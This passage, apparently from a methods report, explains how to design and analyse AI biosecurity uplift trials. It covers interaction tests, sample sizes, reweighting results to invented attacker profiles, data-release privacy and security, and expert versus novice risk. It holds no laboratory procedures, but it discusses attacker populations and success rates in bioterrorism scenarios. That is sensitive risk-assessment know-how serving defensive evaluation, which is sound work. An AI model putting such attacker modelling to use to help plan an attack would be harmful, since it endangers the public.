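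| Participants | Internet-only arm | AI arm | Uplift | Standard error | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 20 of 50 (40%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 20 points | 9.8 points | 0.04 |
| Beginners | 13 of 50 (26%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 14 points | 9.3 points | 0.13 |

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the true uplift is zero, and by convention researchers call a result significant if it is below 0.05. AI therefore "significantly" helped the experienced participants but not the beginners, and it is tempting to conclude that experience increases the uplift. An interaction test checks this by comparing the two uplifts directly:

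1. Calculate the uplift in each group (20 points and 14 points).
2. Subtract one from the other, which gives 6 points.
3. Find the standard error of that difference, √(9.8² + 9.3²) = 13.5 points.
4. Divide the difference by its standard error, which gives 0.44. The result is significant if this number is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

The p-value for the interaction is 0.66, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −20 to 32 points, so there is no good evidence either that experience matters or that it doesn't.

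In *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)*, a manual for judging claims about effect modifiers, Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020) warn that finding significance in one group but not in another is "of little use". This often happens by chance. If the true uplift is the same in two groups, and each has an 80% chance of showing a significant uplift, exactly one of them will do so 32% of the time. If each has a 50% chance, this will happen half the time.

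For a trait measured on a scale, such as hours of laboratory work, analysts usually fit a model to everyone at once:

**log odds of success = b₀ + b₁ · AI + b₂ · trait + b₃ · (AI × trait)**

AI is 1 for people in the AI arm and 0 for everyone else. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 60% success rate means odds of 1.5. b₂ describes how well the trait predicts success without AI, and b₃ describes whether the trait changes the uplift. Raising e to the power b₃ gives a ratio of odds ratios, which is the number that AI's odds ratio is multiplied by with each step up in the trait. A value of 1 means the trait doesn't change the uplift on this scale, and a value of 0.5 means AI's odds ratio halves with each step. In the invented trial, AI's odds ratio is 2.25 for experienced people and 1.90 for beginners, so the ratio of odds ratios is about 1.19.

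### The Active Site subgroup results

Hong and colleagues ran interaction tests on four covariates. They tested them only for the cell culture task, because too few participants succeeded at the later tasks. All the odds ratios below are for an increase of one standard deviation in the covariate, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Covariate | Odds ratio for success, internet-only arm | Odds ratio for success, AI arm | Ratio of odds ratios | P-value for interaction |
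|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology experience | 1.21 (0.75–1.95) | 0.82 (0.50–1.36) | 0.68 (0.34–1.36) | 0.27 |
| Prior AI experience | 1.35 (0.84–2.17) | 0.78 (0.46–1.31) | 0.57 (0.28–1.16) | 0.12 |
| Nonverbal reasoning | 1.95 (1.11–3.44) | 1.84 (0.94–3.62) | 0.94 (0.39–2.27) | 0.90 |
| YouTube searches | 1.62 (0.99–2.67) | 1.08 (0.52–2.30) | 0.66 (0.27–1.65) | 0.38 |

The team planned the first three tests before it learned which arm participants were in. It added the test of YouTube searches later. The searches are also a poor candidate for a trait that changes the uplift, because participants made them during the trial.

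Reasoning predicted success across both arms (odds ratio 1.91), but it has not been shown to change the effect of AI. Its odds ratios were almost the same in the internet-only arm (1.95) and the AI arm (1.84), although only the first was statistically significant (p = 0.020 versus p = 0.075). Someone making the significance mistake might conclude from those p-values that AI makes reasoning ability less important.

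The estimates for the two kinds of experience are much further from 1. Taken at face value, the estimate for biology experience implies an uplift of about 22 percentage points for someone one standard deviation below average in experience and about 5 points for someone one standard deviation above. The equivalent figures for AI experience are about 26 points and 1 point. These conversions are rough because they treat each arm's overall success rate as the rate for an average participant. Differences this large would matter a great deal to anyone applying the results to attackers, if they were real.

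Both estimates suggest that AI helps less skilled participants more, but the intervals are too wide to establish even the direction of the effect. For biology experience, the data are compatible with AI's odds ratio either falling by two-thirds or rising by a third with each standard deviation increase in experience.

Hong and colleagues accurately conclude that their analyses "identified no subgroups showing substantially different treatment effects", but this doesn't mean that experience is irrelevant. Experienced people might have gained most in molecular cloning, where the models made frequent mistakes. The trial had little chance of showing this because there were only 26 successes at that task across both arms.

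### How many participants the test needs

The published interval for biology experience shows how large a trial would have to be to detect an effect of the size observed. The calculation uses logarithms, because the uncertainty in a ratio is roughly symmetrical on a log scale. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so:

**standard error = [ln(1.36) − ln(0.34)] / (2 × 1.96) = 0.354**

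To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% level, a trial needs a standard error no larger than the effect divided by 2.80. (This is 1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for the 80% chance.) The logarithm of 0.68 is −0.386, so:

**required standard error = 0.386 / 2.80 = 0.138**

Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the required number of participants is:

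**153 × (0.354 / 0.138)² ≈ 1,000**

For AI experience, the standard error is 0.36 and the logarithm of 0.57 is −0.56, so the same steps give roughly 500 participants. If these ratios were true, the Active Site trial had about a one-in-five chance of detecting the effect of biology experience and about a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect of AI experience.

The calculation assumes the observed ratios are correct, but they are very uncertain. If the real ratio for biology experience is 0.8, a trial needs about 3,000 people. Showing that experience doesn't matter also needs a large trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests equivalence testing, in which researchers define a range of effects too small to matter and check whether the whole confidence interval falls inside it. If that range is 0.8 to 1.25 and experience has no effect,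 a trial needs about 3,300 people for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

The same guidelines give a rule of thumb that testing an interaction takes about four times the sample needed to test a main effect. When a trait splits participants into two equal groups, each group's uplift estimate has twice the variance (the squared standard error) of the overall estimate, because it uses half as many people. Subtracting one group's estimate from the other adds their variances, so the difference has four times the variance of the overall estimate. The rule assumes that the difference between the groups is as large as the average uplift. If it is half as large, the trial needs 16 times the sample needed to test the main effect.

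The Active Site trial could reliably detect an interaction in cell culture only if the uplift differed by about 44 percentage points between two halves of the sample. With an average uplift of 14 points, one half would have had to gain 36 points while the other lost 8.

### Recruiting people who differ

The cheapest way to make an interaction test more powerful is often to recruit participants who vary more than the Active Site trial's novices did. The novices' biology experience had a standard deviation of less than 5 points on the 30-point scale.

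If each extra point of experience changes AI's odds ratio by the same factor, doubling the spread doubles the effect per standard deviation. The required sample then falls to a quarter:

| Spread of biology experience | Participants needed (5% threshold) | Participants needed (0.5% threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as Active Site | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| 1.5 times as wide | 450 | 760 |
| Twice as wide | 250 | 430 |

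*Principles and Guidelines* recommends the stricter threshold for new claims about the effects of AI. METR's estimate of the Active Site trial's cost works out to about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 1,000 people would cost about $12 million, and one with 250 people about $3 million. The larger trial would probably cost less than that, since many costs are fixed.

A team could double the spread by recruiting half its participants with no experience and half with a score of about 19 out of 30. But that trial would provide no evidence about people in between, and the effect of experience may level off, since the first month in a laboratory might matter more than the fifth year. Recruiting three groups, such as beginners, people with some practice and people who work in laboratories, would be safer but would need somewhat more participants.

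The groups should also be similar in size. If only 16% of participants are experienced, the test needs nearly twice as many people as it would with an even split. Roughly 16% of Active Site's participants scored above its "novice-level" range.

Stratified randomization, which assigns people to arms separately within each level of a trait, prevents a further loss of precision from uneven splits. Active Site's 15 participants with bachelor's degrees were split 12–3 between the arms, so they were only about as informative for estimating the uplift in that group as 10 people divided evenly.

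### Planning one or two tests

A team should decide before the trial which one or two interactions it will test, and on which scale. If none of the traits changes the uplift, the chance of at least one false finding at the 5% level is about 10% with two tests and 40% with ten.

Medical researchers have a long record of false subgroup findings. Schandelmaier and colleagues describe an intentionally absurd analysis of an aspirin trial, in which the drug appeared slightly harmful to people born under Gemini or Libra and beneficial to everyone else. In another trial, aspirin appeared to prevent strokes in men but not in women. Many doctors withheld it from women for years, but later studies did not reproduce the difference.

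ICEMAN is a set of questions for telling such findings from real ones. A companion paper, *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses* (2020), explains how a group of experts chose the questions and tried them out on 17 potential users. There are five for a single trial:

- Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference in advance?
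- Does earlier evidence support it?
- Does an interaction test suggest that chance is an unlikely explanation?
- Did the researchers test only a few traits, or adjust for the number?
- If the trait is continuous, did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs?

A claim, based on the Active Site trial, that AI helps people more if they have used it less before would have low credibility. The published paper contains no predicted direction, and the p-value of 0.12 falls in the range where, under ICEMAN, chance is "a very likely explanation". Earlier evidence points the other way, if anything, since Anand and Idan found that students who were better at using AI gained more from it. The claim does well on the last two questions, because the team planned only three tests and kept experience as a continuous score.

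A trial of tranexamic acid, a drug for severe bleeding, found stronger evidence of an interaction, in this case between treatment and time since injury (p < 0.0001). The drug reduced deaths from bleeding by 32% when patients received it within an hour of injury and by 21% between one and three hours, but seemed to increase them after that.

ICEMAN's cut-offs for p-values (0.05, 0.01 and 0.005) are arbitrary, and the experts who designed it disagreed about them. Nobody has checked its ratings against later replications, partly because researchers rarely try to replicate subgroup findings. ICEMAN also applies only to claims that a trait changes an effect. According to the companion paper, claims of no difference need other criteria, so an analyst can't use a poor ICEMAN rating as evidence that experience doesn't change the uplift.

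Predicting the direction of the effect is hard in uplift trials, because experience could increase or reduce the uplift. The best approach is to make the prediction depend on the task. A team might predict that beginners will gain most on steps where a pilot shows the AI is nearly always right, and that experienced people will gain most where it often makes mistakes. The team should still use a two-sided test so it can detect the opposite result.

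A team can also combine the traits it records into a single test. Kent, Paulus and colleagues (2020), in *The Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) Statement*, call this risk modelling. Analysts use a model that predicts each person's chance of success from all their baseline traits, ignoring which arm they were in. They then compare the uplift among people with low, medium and high predicted chances. The best option is a model built from earlier data, and the next best is one fitted to both arms together. A model fitted only to the internet-only arm will match that arm's random variation too closely, which can create false differences in uplift.

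This method would show whether AI helps people who would probably have failed without it, or mainly those who were already likely to succeed. But it can't separate the effect of laboratory experience from that of AI skill, and an analyst needs to separate them if attackers have a lot of one and little of the other.

### Estimating cautiously

Kent and colleagues expect highly credible interactions to be rare in trials of ordinary size, and warn that models that search the data for interactions tend to exaggerate them. For example, with the standard error of 0.354 from the Active Site figures, a ratio of odds ratios is significant only if it is below 0.5 or above 2. If the true ratio is 0.68, a significant result in the right direction must be below 0.5, so it will overstate the effect.

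Bayesian analysis reduces this problem by combining the data with a prior, a statement made before seeing the results of which effects are plausible. For example, an analyst might be 95% sure that one standard deviation of biology experience changes AI's odds ratio by at most a factor of two in either direction. This prior carries as much information as the Active Site data, so the combined estimate is halfway between no effect and the observed effect on the log scale. The ratio moves from 0.68 to 0.82, with a 95% interval from 0.51 to 1.35.

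The new interval still includes effects large enough to matter, but it excludes the most extreme ones. Because the result depends on the prior, the team should choose the prior before the trial and show how the result changes with a wider one. A prior gives outside analysts a usable estimate instead of a choice between "significant" and "no effect", though it can't make up for missing data.

Hong and colleagues use a Bayesian model to pool all five tasks when estimating the average uplift. Adding traits to a model like this would let the sparse results from cloning and virus production contribute to the subgroup estimates. The model should allow the effect of experience to differ between tasks, since experience may reduce the uplift in one and increase it in another.

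### Pooling records across trials

No single laboratory trial is likely to enrol 1,000 people soon, but seven trials the size of Active Site's would together be precise enough. To combine them, analysts need each participant's arm, traits and results. Published averages aren't enough, because they don't show how the uplift varied between people within a trial.

The trials must also measure traits the same way. An analyst can't combine Active Site's 30-point experience scale with the Los Alamos pilot's statement that its participants had no prior wet-lab experience. If both teams had used the same form, even ten people from Los Alamos would have added a little information.

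Merging records from several trials without accounting for which trial each came from can make a trait appear to change the uplift when it doesn't, just as comparing separate expert and novice trials can. If the trial with more experts also used the better AI model, experts will appear to gain more in the merged data, even if experience made no difference within either trial.

The solution is to estimate the interaction separately within each trial, then average those estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. According to *Nonlinear effects and effect modification at the participant-level in IPD meta-analysis*, a review of pooled medical analyses from 2011 to 2014 found that most of those with adequate descriptions failed to separate differences within trials from differences between them. *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses* still reports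 an "urgent need" for more rigour, and recommends planning within-trial comparisons in advance and keeping continuous traits continuous.

Two-stage pooling works only for traits that vary within each trial. Pooling seven trials that each enrol only novices would precisely estimate small differences among novices, but would provide no information about experts. *Towards causally interpretable meta-analysis* (2019) describes 11 pooled trials of a treatment for kidney disease. Seven had enrolled no African Americans, so the combined result had limited relevance to African American patients. Kent and colleagues call for both pooled data and trials that recruit from broader populations.

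Changes in AI are a bigger problem for uplift trials than for most medical research. If experience reduces the uplift from 2025 models but increases it for 2026 models, a pooled estimate of its effect describes neither. Analysts should therefore publish each trial's estimate alongside the pooled one. They can also check whether people with the same recorded traits had the same uplift in every trial. If the uplifts differ by more than chance can explain, something else is affecting them, such as the model, the task or a trait that nobody recorded.

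### Does recording traits invite false findings?

The more traits a trial records, the more chances there are to find a difference that isn't real. Surveys cited in the ICEMAN companion paper suggest that 14% to 26% of medical trials and meta-analyses emphasise at least one possible effect modifier, and probably only a minority of such claims are true. *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* notes that most trial reports still compare many subgroups one at a time, although guidelines have long emphasised the risk of both false positives and false negatives.

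But a team doesn't have to test every trait it records. It can record ten traits, test two, and publish the other eight as counts of participants and successes in each arm, without p-values or claims about who gained most. A later pooled analysis can use those counts.

An outside analyst can still search a public file for a striking difference, but a dated public plan lets readers see which tests the team chose in advance. Anyone else who uses the data should say how many traits they examined and treat any difference they find as a hypothesis for the next trial.

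Not recording traits would also make false findings harder to correct. Researchers could correct the mistake about aspirin and women only because later studies recorded patients' sex too.

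## Matching participants to an attacker profile

Risk analysts often describe attackers in loose phrases such as "technically skilled" or "moderately capable". To reweight a trial's results, someone must first translate those phrases into the share of attackers in each band the trial used for its participants. This requires only general traits, not details about targets or methods.

An invented profile of individuals attempting a demanding laboratory project might look like this:

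| Field | Best-guess shares | Least certain figure |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory hours | 0–80: 20%; 81–2,000: 50%; more than 2,000: 30% | More than 2,000 hours: 10–60% |
| Subject training | None: 20%; some: 30%; substantial: 40%; doctorate: 10% | Doctorate: 2–30% |
| AI familiarity | Newcomer: 20%; chat user: 40%; agent user: 40% | Agent user: 20–90% |
| Hours a week | 0–10: 40%; 11–20: 40%; more than 20: 20% | More than 20 hours: 5–50% |
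| Duration | Up to 8 weeks: 50%; 9–52 weeks: 40%; more than 52 weeks: 10% | More than 52 weeks: 2–20% |

The writers should add the date and a one-sentence description of the scenario, and note whether the shares count people or attempts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates the number of attackers separately from the number of attempts each one makes. If the most experienced 30% of attackers in this profile tried twice as often as everybody else, they would make 46% of the attempts.

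Murray and colleagues also describe how to get such numbers from experts. Each expert privately gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies in between. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them, and the team combines the revised estimates. To test whether reviewers were paying attention, the team gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which it had falsified along with their justifications. The expert objected to all three, which is encouraging, but this was one person in a field with many real incidents to learn from. Biological attacks are so rare that a reviewer might have no basis for objecting to a false estimate.

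### What published categories contain

The most detailed public attacker categories for biology come from *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025). Righetti, who later co-authored the Active Site trial, divides potential lone attackers into people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with STEM bachelor's degrees, and everyone else. Righetti also estimates that, of those willing to put in one month of effort, about 32% would continue for three months and 8% for a year, although the range for a year runs from 2% to 30%.

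For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues suggest a five-level RAND scale that runs from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) uses a single quantity, an attacker's "power", which raises the chance of success at every step of an attack.

| Published field | Could a trial match it? |
|---|---|
| Education group (Righetti) | Yes, from level and field codes |
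| Months of effort (Righetti) | Partly, since a month could mean 20 hours or 160 |
| Team of up to five people (Righetti) | Not if participants work alone |
| Budget and facilities (Righetti) | Not if the trial supplies everything |
| Hobbyist to state operation (Murray and colleagues) | Only near the hobbyist end |
| Power (Sandberg and Nelson) | No, because it merges skill with resources |

Even matching on education takes some care, because "STEM bachelor" covers both microbiologists and civil engineers. One of Righetti's thresholds of concern is met if, in a trial, AI enables 10 percentage points more STEM bachelors to complete a difficult laboratory procedure. The Active Site results are a poor test of that threshold, because only 22 of the 153 participants had a bachelor's or master's degree in any subject.

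### A worked example

Take an invented trial with 200 participants, most of them beginners, and apply the laboratory hours from the profile above:

| Experience | Participants | Share of participants | Share of attackers | Uplift | Weight per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 140 | 70% | 20% | 2 points | 0.29 |
| Middle | 50 | 25% | 50% | 8 points | 2 |
| High | 10 | 5% | 30% | 15 points | 6 |

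Each group's weight is its share of attackers divided by its share of participants. The trial's unweighted average is 0.70 × 2 + 0.25 × 8 + 0.05 × 15 = 4.15 points. The average weighted to the attacker profile is 0.20 × 2 + 0.50 × 8 + 0.30 × 15 = 8.9 points, more than twice as much.

The price of reweighting is precision. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted participants who would give an equally precise answer:

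**effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)**

Here the weights add up to 200 and their squares add up to about 571, so the effective sample size is 40,000 / 571, or 70. If about 30% of people in every group succeed, the margin of error grows from about ±13 percentage points for the trial average to about ±21 for the attacker estimate.

The ten highly experienced people carry 30% of the weight and supply half of the 8.9 points. With five of them in each arm, one extra success in the AI arm would raise the measured uplift in that band by 20 points and the attacker estimate by 6. (Groups of five can only differ by multiples of 20 points, so the 15 in the table has to be read as the true uplift, which a real trial could only estimate roughly.)

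Recruitment can solve this problem, but no statistical method can. If the same 200 places had been split equally among the bands, the effective sample size would have been about 175. Equal groups also suit a team that doesn't know which profile analysts will use, because the effective sample size can then never fall below a third of the real one.

### When no participant resembles the attacker

An analyst can give more weight to a band of ten people, though that is a small number, but can't weight a band with nobody in it. The Active Site trial has this problem with transfection, which its virus production task required. Hong and colleagues report that the AI arm's average experience score for transfection was 0.1 out of 6, with a standard deviation of 0.3. These figures imply that nobody in the AI arm scored above 3, since a single score of 4 would have pushed the standard deviation above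 0.4. An analyst therefore can't use the trial to estimate how AI affects people who are well trained in transfection, whatever weights they choose.

The analyst can leave that part of the answer blank or estimate it with a model. Suppose the invented trial had lost its ten experienced participants. An analyst who left the gap blank would report an average uplift of 6.3 points for the 70% of attackers whom the trial covers, and no estimate for the other 30%. If experienced people succeed half the time without AI, then AI can't raise or lower their success rate by more than 50 points, so the uplift for the whole profile must still be between −10.6 and 19.4 points.

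Extrapolating gives a much neater answer, but the answer depends on the model:

| Assumption about experienced people | Their uplift | Uplift for the whole profile |
|---|---|---|
| The rise from 2 to 8 points continues | 14 points | 8.6 points |
| The rise levels off | 8 points | 6.8 points |
| They no longer need AI | 0 points | 4.4 points |

All three fit the data on the other two bands equally well.

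Extrapolating from the real trial works less well. In cell culture, AI multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8 on average, and this odds ratio appeared to be multiplied by 0.68 for each additional standard deviation of biology experience. An experienced person with 19 points on the 30-point scale would be about three standard deviations above the average participant. At that level, the trend gives an odds ratio of about 0.56, which would mean that AI makes trained people considerably worse at growing cells. That is hard to believe, and the data barely support it, since the two ends of the trend's 95% interval give odds ratios of 0.07 and 4.5.

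The blank should therefore be the headline result. Extrapolations are fine as scenarios, provided that each one appears next to the assumption behind it.

### Why separate totals are not enough

Published totals can also hide a gap. Suppose two trials each have 100 participants:

| Participants | Trial A | Trial B |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory-trained and familiar with AI | 50 | 25 |
| Laboratory-trained but unfamiliar with AI | 0 | 25 |
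| Untrained but familiar with AI | 0 | 25 |
| Untrained and unfamiliar with AI | 50 | 25 |

Both teams can report that half their participants were laboratory-trained and half were familiar with AI. But only Trial B includes anyone who is laboratory-trained but unfamiliar with AI, such as a technician who left the laboratory years ago and never started using chatbots.

Suppose AI adds 20 points for people with both traits and 5 points for everyone else. An analyst who looks up "trained people" in Trial A will find an uplift of 20 points and apply it to the technician, for whom the correct figure is 5. The same row in Trial B shows 12.5 points, which is also wrong. Trial B's team could publish the correct figure by splitting the results by both traits at once, but Trial A's team couldn't, because Trial A has no trained participants who lack the other trait.

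Separate totals for each trait are enough if the traits' effects are additive. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* uses an additive model, so the analyst needs only the average of each trait in the new population. However, someone has to check that the effects are additive, and Trial A can't be used for this because its two traits always occur together.

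Hong and colleagues report their participants' education, laboratory experience and attitudes to AI in separate tables, so readers can't tell whether the 22 graduates also had the most laboratory experience.

Attacker profiles can have the same fault. If a profile says only that half of attackers are trained and half are familiar with AI, the share who are trained but unfamiliar with AI could be anything from 0% to 50%. The profile should include at least a rough estimate of how AI familiarity differs between trained and untrained attackers.

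### How to release the data

A joint table solves most of this. Each row covers one combination of traits and lists the numbers of people and successes in each arm. With two arms, three levels of experience and three of AI familiarity, the table has nine rows and 36 numbers, which fit on half a page. Trials could instead publish a record for each participant, or let approved researchers work with the records under supervision.

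| Format | What an outside analyst can do | Privacy cost | Security cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual records | Choose any bands, traits, time limit or model | High in a small local trial | Moderate if the records show progress at each step |
| Joint table | Reweight by the traits in the table | Low after merging small groups | Low |
| Controlled access | Nearly anything, after a delay | Low if staff check what leaves | Low if staff vet applicants |

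Individual records are the most useful, but removing names doesn't make them anonymous. The Active Site trial took place in one city over one summer, and only one person in its AI arm had completed less than a year of college. In a public file, anyone who knew that person had taken part could find their row and see their other answers and which tasks they failed. Recording traits in broader bands helps, and a large trial might be able to show that no combination of traits in its file identifies anyone, but a trial with 153 people probably can't.

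Publishing records of what participants did poses a greater security risk than publishing their traits. Detailed progress records can show where people get stuck and which kinds of AI help let them continue, and chat transcripts show this much more clearly. Transcripts don't belong in a public file, and reweighting can be done without them. Active Site had an advisory board assess the risks of publishing before it authorised the paper, and a data release should go through the same review.

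In joint tables, the usual way to protect privacy is to merge or hide groups of fewer than about five people, but rare groups are often the ones that matter most to an attacker profile. In the worked example, splitting the ten experienced people by arm and by three levels of AI familiarity would leave one or two in most groups. Hiding those groups would remove 30% of the attacker profile. It's better to keep the experienced band and merge the levels of AI familiarity within it. The team should also check that nobody can recover a hidden number by subtracting one published table from another.

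Controlled access avoids having to choose the traits in advance, but someone has to manage it. One way to limit the work is for outsiders to send in code, which the trial team runs on the private records before checking the output and sending it back. Hong and colleagues have published their analysis code, so an outsider would only have to adapt it. Outsiders can first test their code on a synthetic file of invented people whose traits follow patterns similar to those of the real participants. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* demonstrates its methods on a synthetic copy of an HIV trial's data because the real data are not open. Access can also end when a team disbands, so the records should go to an archive that will outlast the team.

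Every team can publish a joint table, so that should be the minimum. Teams running small trials should also offer individual records through controlled access.

### What a participant's record can't show

Even when participants match an attacker profile, a trial may not reproduce the conditions an attacker would face. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, and they caution against concluding that the same people could have set up a laboratory themselves. The participants also completed separate tasks without combining them into one project. Righetti accounts for this by estimating the chance of success in a laboratory separately from the chance of success outside ideal conditions. An uplift trial like Active Site's provides evidence only about the chance of success in a laboratory.

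Motive and secrecy could raise or lower the measured uplift. A determined attacker keeps trying for longer, which leaves more time to get help from AI but also more time to succeed without it. Somebody who can't safely ask a colleague for advice might depend more on AI. Active Site's ban on messaging imitates that isolation, but its participants had no reason to hide what they were doing.

A trial of individuals is hard to apply to a team because it doesn't test teams. If one member knows laboratory work and another knows AI, the team doesn't fit any row of a joint table. Even when the members are identical, the team's uplift can differ from theirs. Suppose AI raises each person's chance of success from 10% to 20%, and three people try independently. The chance that at least one succeeds rises from 27% to 49%, so the uplift is 22 percentage points for the team and 10 for each member. But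 if AI raises each person's chance from 60% to 80%, the team's chance rises only from 94% to 99%.

AI may also change how many people try. Everyone in a trial attempts the task, so the trial can't measure this. Suppose 100 people would try without AI and 5% would succeed, while 200 would try with AI and 8% would succeed. AI would then add 11 successes, but multiplying the 3-point uplift by the original 100 people gives only three. In Righetti's AI scenario, the rate of attempts doubles among people without PhDs.

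### Varying the profile

Since the shares in an attacker profile are guesses, an analyst should calculate the result for several profiles. These use the same invented trial:

| Profile (low, middle, high experience) | Uplift | Effective sample size | Weight on the ten experienced people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly beginners (60%, 30%, 10%) | 5.1 points | 186 | 10% |
| Central (20%, 50%, 30%) | 8.9 points | 70 | 30% |
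| Mostly experienced (10%, 30%, 60%) | 11.6 points | 26 | 60% |

Trials should report the effective sample size next to each estimate because the highest uplift estimate has the weakest evidence. The result in the bottom row depends mainly on ten people.

The analyst can then vary a second trait. Suppose half the participants in every experience band are agent users, and AI adds 6 points more for them than for other participants. If 20% of attackers are agent users, the central estimate falls by 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 points, to 7.1. If 90% are, it rises by 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 points, to 11.3. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* recommends calculating a confidence interval at each end of the range and plotting the results, so that readers with their own view of how common the trait is among attackers can find the matching estimate.

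It also recommends treating a trait as an effect modifier if its estimated effect is large enough to matter, even when the p-value is high, because trials usually have too few participants to settle the question. This is compatible with testing only one or two traits. A team needs good evidence to claim that experience changes uplift, but an analyst estimating uplift among attackers has to assume something about experience, and assuming that it makes no difference is also a guess. For the Active Site trial, this means including biology experience and AI experience in any reweighting and accepting the wide interval that results.

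### Bounding the effect of a trait nobody measured

If the trial never recorded a trait, the analyst has to guess its effect on uplift as well as how common it is among attackers. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2022), in *Causal effect on a target population*, work out how large the resulting error can be. In a simple version:

**error = change in uplift per unit of the trait × unexplained gap between attackers and participants**

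The gap is called "unexplained" because the recorded traits may account for part of it. Suppose attackers are one standard deviation more persistent than participants, and each standard deviation of persistence adds 4 points of uplift. If persistence is unrelated to the recorded traits, leaving it out makes the estimate 4 points too low. If experienced people also tend to be more persistent, reweighting by experience might close 0.4 standard deviations of the gap, leaving an error of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points.

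An analyst can use this to ask how strong a hidden trait would have to be to change a decision. Suppose a developer would add safeguards if the uplift were 10 points or more, and the central estimate is 8.9. The corrected estimates would be:

| Extra uplift per standard deviation | Unexplained gap of 0.5 | Unexplained gap of 1 | Unexplained gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 9.4 | 9.9 | 10.9 |
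| 2 points | 9.9 | 10.9 | 12.9 |
| 4 points | 10.9 | 12.9 | 16.9 |

Six of the nine combinations cross the line, so an estimate below 10 shouldn't reassure the developer much. A trait that reduces uplift would lower the estimate by the same amounts. To judge which rows are realistic, the analyst can compare them with the traits the trial recorded. If none of those changed the uplift by more than 2 points per standard deviation, anyone proposing a hidden trait that changes it by 4 should explain what that trait might be.

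The method makes strong assumptions. The uplift must change steadily with the trait, the traits must roughly follow bell curves, and they must be related to one another in the same way among attackers as among participants. The last assumption could easily fail if, for example, persistent attackers are mostly self-taught. Colnet and colleagues also show that using a linear model to fill in a missing trait from the recorded ones cannot replace this analysis, because the filled-in values contain no new information.

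### Do experts matter most?

Some people who work on biosecurity think trials of novices study the wrong group. They argue that experts will benefit from a better model first, because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. By the time a trial shows that beginners can complete a difficult project with AI, trained people may have been getting dangerous amounts of help for years. Past cases also suggest that trained people deserve attention. The chief suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters was a senior researcher in biological defence. METR acknowledges that the Active Site trial directly addressed only the threat of a novice attempting laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

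The usual reply is that there are far more novices. Righetti's central estimates make it possible to compare the two arguments. The table below covers laboratory success only, and assumes that people in a group are equally likely to try whatever their ability and whether or not they have AI:

| Group | Share of those who try | Success without AI | Success in the AI scenario | Share of successes without AI | Share of extra successes from AI |
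|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhDs | 2% | 20% | 40% | 53% | 10% |
| STEM bachelors | 23% | 1% | 11% | 35% | 69% |
| Everyone else | 76% | 0.1% | 1% | 12% | 21% |

PhDs are a tiny share of those who try, but they account for about half of the successes without AI. They account for only a tenth of the successes that AI adds, even though AI helps each PhD more than it helps each non-PhD. The success rates with AI are Righetti's assumptions about a future system, not measurements.

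These estimates imply that about 13 people with bachelor's degrees try for every PhD who does. If AI raises the bachelor's group's success rate by 1 percentage point, PhDs will account for more of the extra successes if their own rate rises by more than about 13 points. But if AI adds more than about 6 points for the bachelor's group, PhDs can't account for more of them, because they already succeed 20% of the time and can gain at most 80 points. So experts could be the main concern only while AI helps less trained people slightly.

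Sandberg and Nelson reach a similar conclusion using a model in which weak attackers vastly outnumber powerful ones. A powerful attacker is still the most likely culprit when a successful attack takes several steps, but weaker attackers quickly become more likely as the number of steps falls. If AI in effect removes steps, it shifts risk towards weaker attackers. In cybersecurity, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) found no consistent pattern across nine attack scenarios, with AI helping low-level attackers more in some and high-level attackers more in others.

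A trial of novices still can't replace a trial of experts. The calculation rests on guesses about how many people would try, and Righetti's estimate of the number of PhDs with enough money ranges from 40,000 to 400,000. It also treats every success as equally harmful, though an expert might do more damage. The early-warning argument doesn't depend on the number of potential attackers, and it is a good reason to measure experts' uplift now.

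A crossover trial can measure uplift with few experts. Each expert does one task with AI and a similar task without it. Half of them use AI for the first task and half for the second. Comparing each expert's two results removes most of the effect of differences between experts, such as those between a new postdoc and a laboratory head. But what an expert learns from the AI in the first task may help with the second, and it's hard to devise two laboratory tasks that are equally difficult without being nearly the same.

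A simpler option for a team already planning a novice trial is to replace some of the beginners with highly experienced people. In the worked example, replacing 30 of the 140 beginners in this way would raise the effective sample size for the central profile from 70 to about 131.
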